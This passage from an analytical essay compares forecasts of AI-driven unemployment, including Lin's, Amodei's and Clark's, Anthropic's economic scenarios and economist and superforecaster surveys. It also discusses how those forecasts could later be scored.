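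*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes such scenarios for assuming that AI will progress without interruption while people gradually lose power. This assumption may be wrong, because people who still have votes, jobs and the ability to strike could slow AI down. Kulveit and colleagues expected people to notice their loss of power, but thought that competition between companies and between countries would put those who resisted at a disadvantage. They admitted that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing the outcome they described.

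On any of these views, citizens would get better terms by bargaining early. While employers still need them, workers can demand a share of AI companies, a legal right to support, or an independent fund that politicians can't easily raid. Later governments could still seize the property or repeal the laws, but they would have to do so openly and against opposition. If voters first asked for a basic income after losing their jobs, it would depend on the goodwill of whoever then controlled the machines.

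## How other forecasts compare

Lin's forecast goes further than almost any other with a date or a number. Anthropic's chief executive has warned of a sharp rise in unemployment by about 2030, while one of the company's co-founders expects slower change. The typical economist expects most adults to still be in the labour force in 2050. These forecasts conflict less than they appear to, because the forecasters were answering different questions.

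### Forecasts from inside Anthropic

In *What Is Anthropic Thinking?*, Thompson (2026) summarised Amodei's best-known forecast about jobs as the loss of half of all entry-level white-collar jobs, with unemployment rising as high as 20 percent, possibly within five years. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) dates the forecast to 2025 and gives the unemployment range as 10 to 20 percent, so the five years would end in about 2030. The predicted job losses are limited to entry-level positions, which makes this a much smaller claim than the loss of half of all white-collar jobs.

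Losing half of entry-level cognitive jobs would not be enough to raise unemployment to the 20 percent in Amodei's forecast. Anthropic's economists classify 62 percent of American workers, or about 104 million people, as cognitive workers. If a fifth of their jobs are entry-level, losing half of those would put about 10 million people out of work. Even if none of them found another job, unemployment would rise only from 4 to about 10 percent. Reaching 20 percent would take another 17 million job losses among experienced or manual workers. Even then, four-fifths of the labour force would still have jobs, so Amodei's worst case for 2030 is far less severe than Lin's end point.

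Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark has been more moderate. In a 2025 episode of Conversations with Tyler, *Jack Clark on AI's Uneven Impact (Ep. 242)*, he expected AI to bring economic growth of 3 to 5 percent, not the 20 to 30 percent that some enthusiasts predict, partly because the physical world is slow to change. He guessed that AI would affect skilled trades last, especially gardening, where customers pay for a particular person's taste. He pointed out that even Anthropic sends people to sell Claude. He also saw a high chance of a political movement to freeze many jobs in "bureaucratic amber".

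A year later, Clark told Thompson that he disagreed with Amodei's forecast. He thought the outcome depended on choices society could still make, and that big changes in employment take a long time to work through an economy. Clark has since directed the project behind Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* (2026), which includes a scenario with growth of 15 percent a year by 2030. That is far above his own range, but Anthropic gives the scenario no probability, so it doesn't show that he has changed his mind.

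### Anthropic's scenarios

Anthropic's June policy framework sets out three unemployment thresholds for government action: about 5 percent, about 10 percent, and above any historical peak. None has a date. The figure of nearly 20 percent unemployment among cognitive workers comes from Anthropic's September paper on economic scenarios, which describes three possible paths to the start of 2030, starting from measurements of AI use in mid-2026.

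| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the economy's tasks that AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| How often people use AI for those tasks | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Share of that use in which AI replaces the worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks for every 100 automated | 50 | 25 | 0 |
| Unemployment among cognitive workers | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Unemployment among all workers | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

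Multiplying the first two rows gives the share of all tasks in which AI plays a part. That share is 30 percent in the extreme scenario, compared with about 1.4 percent in mid-2026, so it would have to double every nine or ten months. In the extreme scenario, it is also about four times as hard as it is now for displaced workers to find a job outside their own group of occupations. The overall unemployment rate is higher than the 8 percent from counting only desk jobs, because Anthropic's cognitive group also includes teachers, nurses and sales staff.

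The 17.9 percent figure depends heavily on how quickly pay adjusts. Anthropic's economists assumed that half the gap between actual pay and the level that would clear the market closes each year. If pay adjusted at once, only 2.6 percent of cognitive workers would be unemployed, but they would earn 42 percent less than they would without AI. If pay adjusted very slowly, 24 percent would be unemployed.

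The model also omits the further jobs lost when unemployed people spend less, as Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026) points out. Some of the economists who reviewed the model considered the extreme scenario a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one understated what is already visible in the data.

Even the extreme scenario covers only the start of Lin's sequence. It doesn't include advanced robots, which is the main reason it stops in 2030. In the scenario, workers outside the cognitive group earn a third more than they would without AI, so a displaced clerk who manages to become an electrician does well, whereas Lin expects the electrician's job to disappear too.

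### Panels of economists and forecasters

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), from the Forecasting Research Institute, offers the most direct comparison for Lin's end-of-2027 date. In April and May 2026, the institute asked AI experts and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) about AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. It would have to do so on at least 90 percent of the useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost of a person.

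The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such AI existed. Assuming that happened, the median expert expected the agreement in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047, and experts gave a 25 percent chance of it by 2039. Multiplying the experts' 25 percent chance by 2039 and 50 percent chance by 2050 by the 80 percent gives rough overall chances of 20 and 40 percent.

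Lin's standard is stricter in one way, since he compares AI with the best person in each field, but looser in others, since he allows a few exceptions and sets no limit on cost. These differences can hardly explain a gap of more than 20 years. The panel's dates now look too late. Its members answered before the best score on freelance projects rose from about 4 to 41 percent. The median expert also predicted that by the end of 2026 AI would be able to complete software tasks 3.4 hours long with 80 percent reliability. METR measured a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours 6 minutes on 8 May, before the survey closed.

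Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger and colleagues asked 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and policy institutes, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public about the economy. The median economist expected American unemployment to be 5 percent in both 2030 and 2050. The median economist also expected labour force participation, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, to fall from about 62 percent to 61 percent in 2030 and 58 percent in 2050, largely because the population is ageing.

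Economists also gave a 14 percent chance that AI would progress so rapidly that by 2030 it surpassed people at most cognitive and physical tasks, with robots that could work in any home or factory. If that happened, they expected unemployment of only 6 percent and labour force participation of 55 percent in 2050, with AI reducing the labour force by about 10 million people. They did not forecast wages directly, but expected median household income to rise from about $81,000 in 2023 to $100,000 in 2050, adjusted for inflation.

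They were much less certain about this future. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the survey, gives their 80 percent range for participation in 2050 as 45.5 to 61 percent. If 95 percent of the Americans who now have jobs became unemployable, only about 3 percent of adults would be working, far below the bottom of that range.

### The forecasts side by side

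| Who | What | By when | Probability | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lin, 2026 | AI equals the best experts in nearly every field | End of 2027 | None reported | Personal judgement |
| Lin, 2026 | Almost everyone permanently unemployable | No date | "Very likely" | Personal judgement |
| Amodei, 2025 | Half of entry-level white-collar jobs lost; unemployment of 10–20% | About 2030 | None reported | Personal judgement |
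| Clark, 2026 | Large changes in employment take a long time | No date | None | His reading of the data |
| Anthropic, extreme scenario | 11.9% unemployment; 17.9% among cognitive workers | Start of 2030 | None | Economic model |
| Anthropic staff, 2026 | AI can do at least 80% of their own present work | 2030 | More than half of staff expect it | Company survey |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | AI beats 90th-percentile professionals in all mainly non-physical work | 2050 | About 40% | Expert panel |
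| Karger and colleagues, economists | 5% unemployment; 58% participation | 2050 | Median forecast | Survey |
| The same economists, if AI progress is rapid | 6% unemployment; 55% participation | 2050 | 14% for rapid progress | Survey |
| Barnett, 2025 | Wages fall below subsistence | 2045 | About one in three | Economic theory |

Several of these forecasts could come true together. Suppose AI matches the best experts in early 2028, half of all entry-level office jobs disappear by 2030, unemployment reaches 10 percent, and labor force participation falls to 61 percent. Lin would have been nearly right about the technology, Amodei right about jobs, and the economists right about participation in 2030. It would still be too early to know whether Lin was right that people would be permanently unemployable.

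### What drives the disagreement

Karger and colleagues found that experts' forecasts for the economy differed mainly because the experts disagreed about what highly capable AI would do to it, not about how soon such AI would arrive. Even in the rapid-progress case, which assumes most of Lin's technical premise as well as the robots, the median economist forecasts unemployment of 6 percent.

The adoption lag could account for that figure in 2030. Many of the economists pointed out that electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity, and that power stations and data centres take years to build. The lag is a weaker explanation for 2050, when employers would have had 20 years to adopt machines that were already as cheap and reliable as people. For the 2050 forecast to be right, there would still have to be plenty of work that customers want people to do or that machines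 haven't learned. The economists did expect care and service occupations to grow to 57 percent of the labour force if progress was rapid.

Some of the economists, however, may not have fully accepted the premise that machines can do most physical and cognitive work. Under that premise, they forecast growth of about 3.5 percent a year in 2050. Anthropic's extreme scenario reaches 15 percent in 2030 without any robots. That scenario assumes very fast adoption, so the two figures are not strictly comparable, but a gap that large suggests that many economists were adjusting past trends instead of working out what an economy with such machines would be like.

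The forecasts also depend on how many new human tasks the forecasters expect. In the modest scenario, Anthropic's economists assumed one new human task for every two that AI automates, which is roughly what happened in the United States between 1987 and 2017. From 1947 to 1987, new tasks roughly kept pace with automation. In the extreme scenario, they assumed no new human tasks. Lin must assume something similar, at least for tasks that people could keep for long.

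Answers about Nobel-level discoveries in Anthropic's October survey show that its staff expect much more from AI than the public does. According to the company's September paper, 40 percent of adults think AI will never make such a discovery. When Anthropic's economists put the public's answers about AI into their model, the typical result was 4.6 percent unemployment in 2030.

Knowing about AI doesn't by itself lead people to Lin's conclusion. The AI experts in the survey by Karger and colleagues forecast labor force participation of 54 percent in 2050 if progress was rapid, only one point below the economists' forecast, though they expected 8 percent unemployment and the economists expected 6. Anthropic's staff may expect more because of where they work, or because they answered several months later, after much better models had appeared. The timing can matter a great deal. According to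 *A visualization of changing AGI timelines 2023 2026* (2026), the forecasters Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland pushed back their dates for human-level AI during 2025, then brought them forward in 2026.

### How far to trust insiders

Insiders see new models months before anyone else, and their mistakes about AI's abilities have not all been overestimates. Clark said on Conversations with Tyler that he had repeatedly underestimated AI progress. So did the outside experts who expected that AI would not handle three-hour software tasks until late 2026. Lin's view on whether broadly superhuman AI could arrive around the end of 2027 therefore deserves more attention than that of a panel that gives 2050, even allowing for his possible financial interest.

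Insiders have a much worse record on jobs. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a man could do. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped make modern AI possible, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because within five years AI would read scans better than they could. Software became good at reading many kinds of scan, but hospitals were still hiring radiologists a decade later. Simon was wrong about the technology, and his mistake is weaker evidence against Lin's forecast now that AI can do so much more. Hinton's mistake is more relevant to Lin because Hinton assumed that a whole occupation would end once AI could do one of its tasks.

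Economists and statisticians have not done much better. Anthropic's labour-market researchers cite a well-known study that classed about a quarter of American jobs as vulnerable to offshoring. Ten years later, employment in most of those jobs was still growing healthily. The US government's forecasts for each occupation usually got the direction right, but were hardly more accurate than extending past trends in a straight line. All these forecasts concerned changes that left most work to people, so they are poor evidence about what would happen if machines could do nearly everything.

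Lin, Amodei and Clark all work at Anthropic but expect different things for jobs, so inside knowledge doesn't settle the question either. They can learn from unreleased models what AI will soon be able to do, but not how quickly a hospital will reorganise its wards or what people will pay a human to do for them.

### What can be scored, and when

Lin's date for broadly superhuman AI can be checked in early 2028, though someone would first have to choose a test. If the best AI still failed a fifth of the ordinary freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index, Lin would be wrong, because AI would clearly not have matched the best experts in nearly every field. A perfect score would not prove him right, because the index compares AI with competent professionals, not the best ones. Judges would have to assess his other examples, filmmaking and politics. His accuracy can't be scored numerically,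 because no probability was reported for this date. The 20 percent chance reported by Free Press Journal is for a different outcome, that AI eventually sidelines humanity.

The forecast about 2027 is easier to check. American unemployment figures for December 2027 should appear in early 2028, and 10 percent, the level Anthropic's framework compares to a recession, would be a generous threshold for mass unemployment. Forecasters often use the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability someone gave and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so a perfect score is zero. If "extremely low" means 2 percent, Lin would score 0.0004 if unemployment stays under 10 percent and 0.96 if it doesn't. Someone who gave mass unemployment a 10 percent chance would score 0.01 in the first case, which is also excellent. Few forecasters expect mass unemployment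 so soon, so Lin would earn little credit for being right.

Unemployment would barely differ between the scenarios at the start of 2028, but AI use would differ enough to measure. Anthropic's economists assume that AI's reach and its adoption both follow S-shaped curves. Their formula implies that AI would by then play a part in about 2 percent of the economy's tasks in the modest scenario, 4 percent in the substantial one and 7 percent in the extreme one. In Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026), the economists say the next year or two could show which path the economy is on, though other shocks could obscure the early signs.

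Testing Lin's prediction that second jobs will be brief requires different data. American statisticians survey people every two years about jobs they have lost and what they did next. If Lin is right, people who move to a new occupation should start losing their new jobs sooner than people who moved in earlier years did. A rise in unemployment without this pattern could equally be explained by an ordinary recession or by workers slowly changing occupations.

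Permanent unemployability has no deadline, but evidence can still make it less likely. Suppose someone gives Lin an even chance of being right. She thinks that if he is right, there is a 60 percent chance that fewer than half of American adults will have a job in 2035, and that if he is wrong, the chance is 2 percent. If at least half still have jobs in 2035, her confidence in Lin should fall to

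(0.5 × 0.4) / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.98) ≈ 29 percent.

Someone who expected the change to take until 2060 would lower her confidence much less. Lin could make this part of his forecast testable by naming a year and the share of adults he expects to be working then, much as Barnett gave a date and a probability for the collapse of wages.
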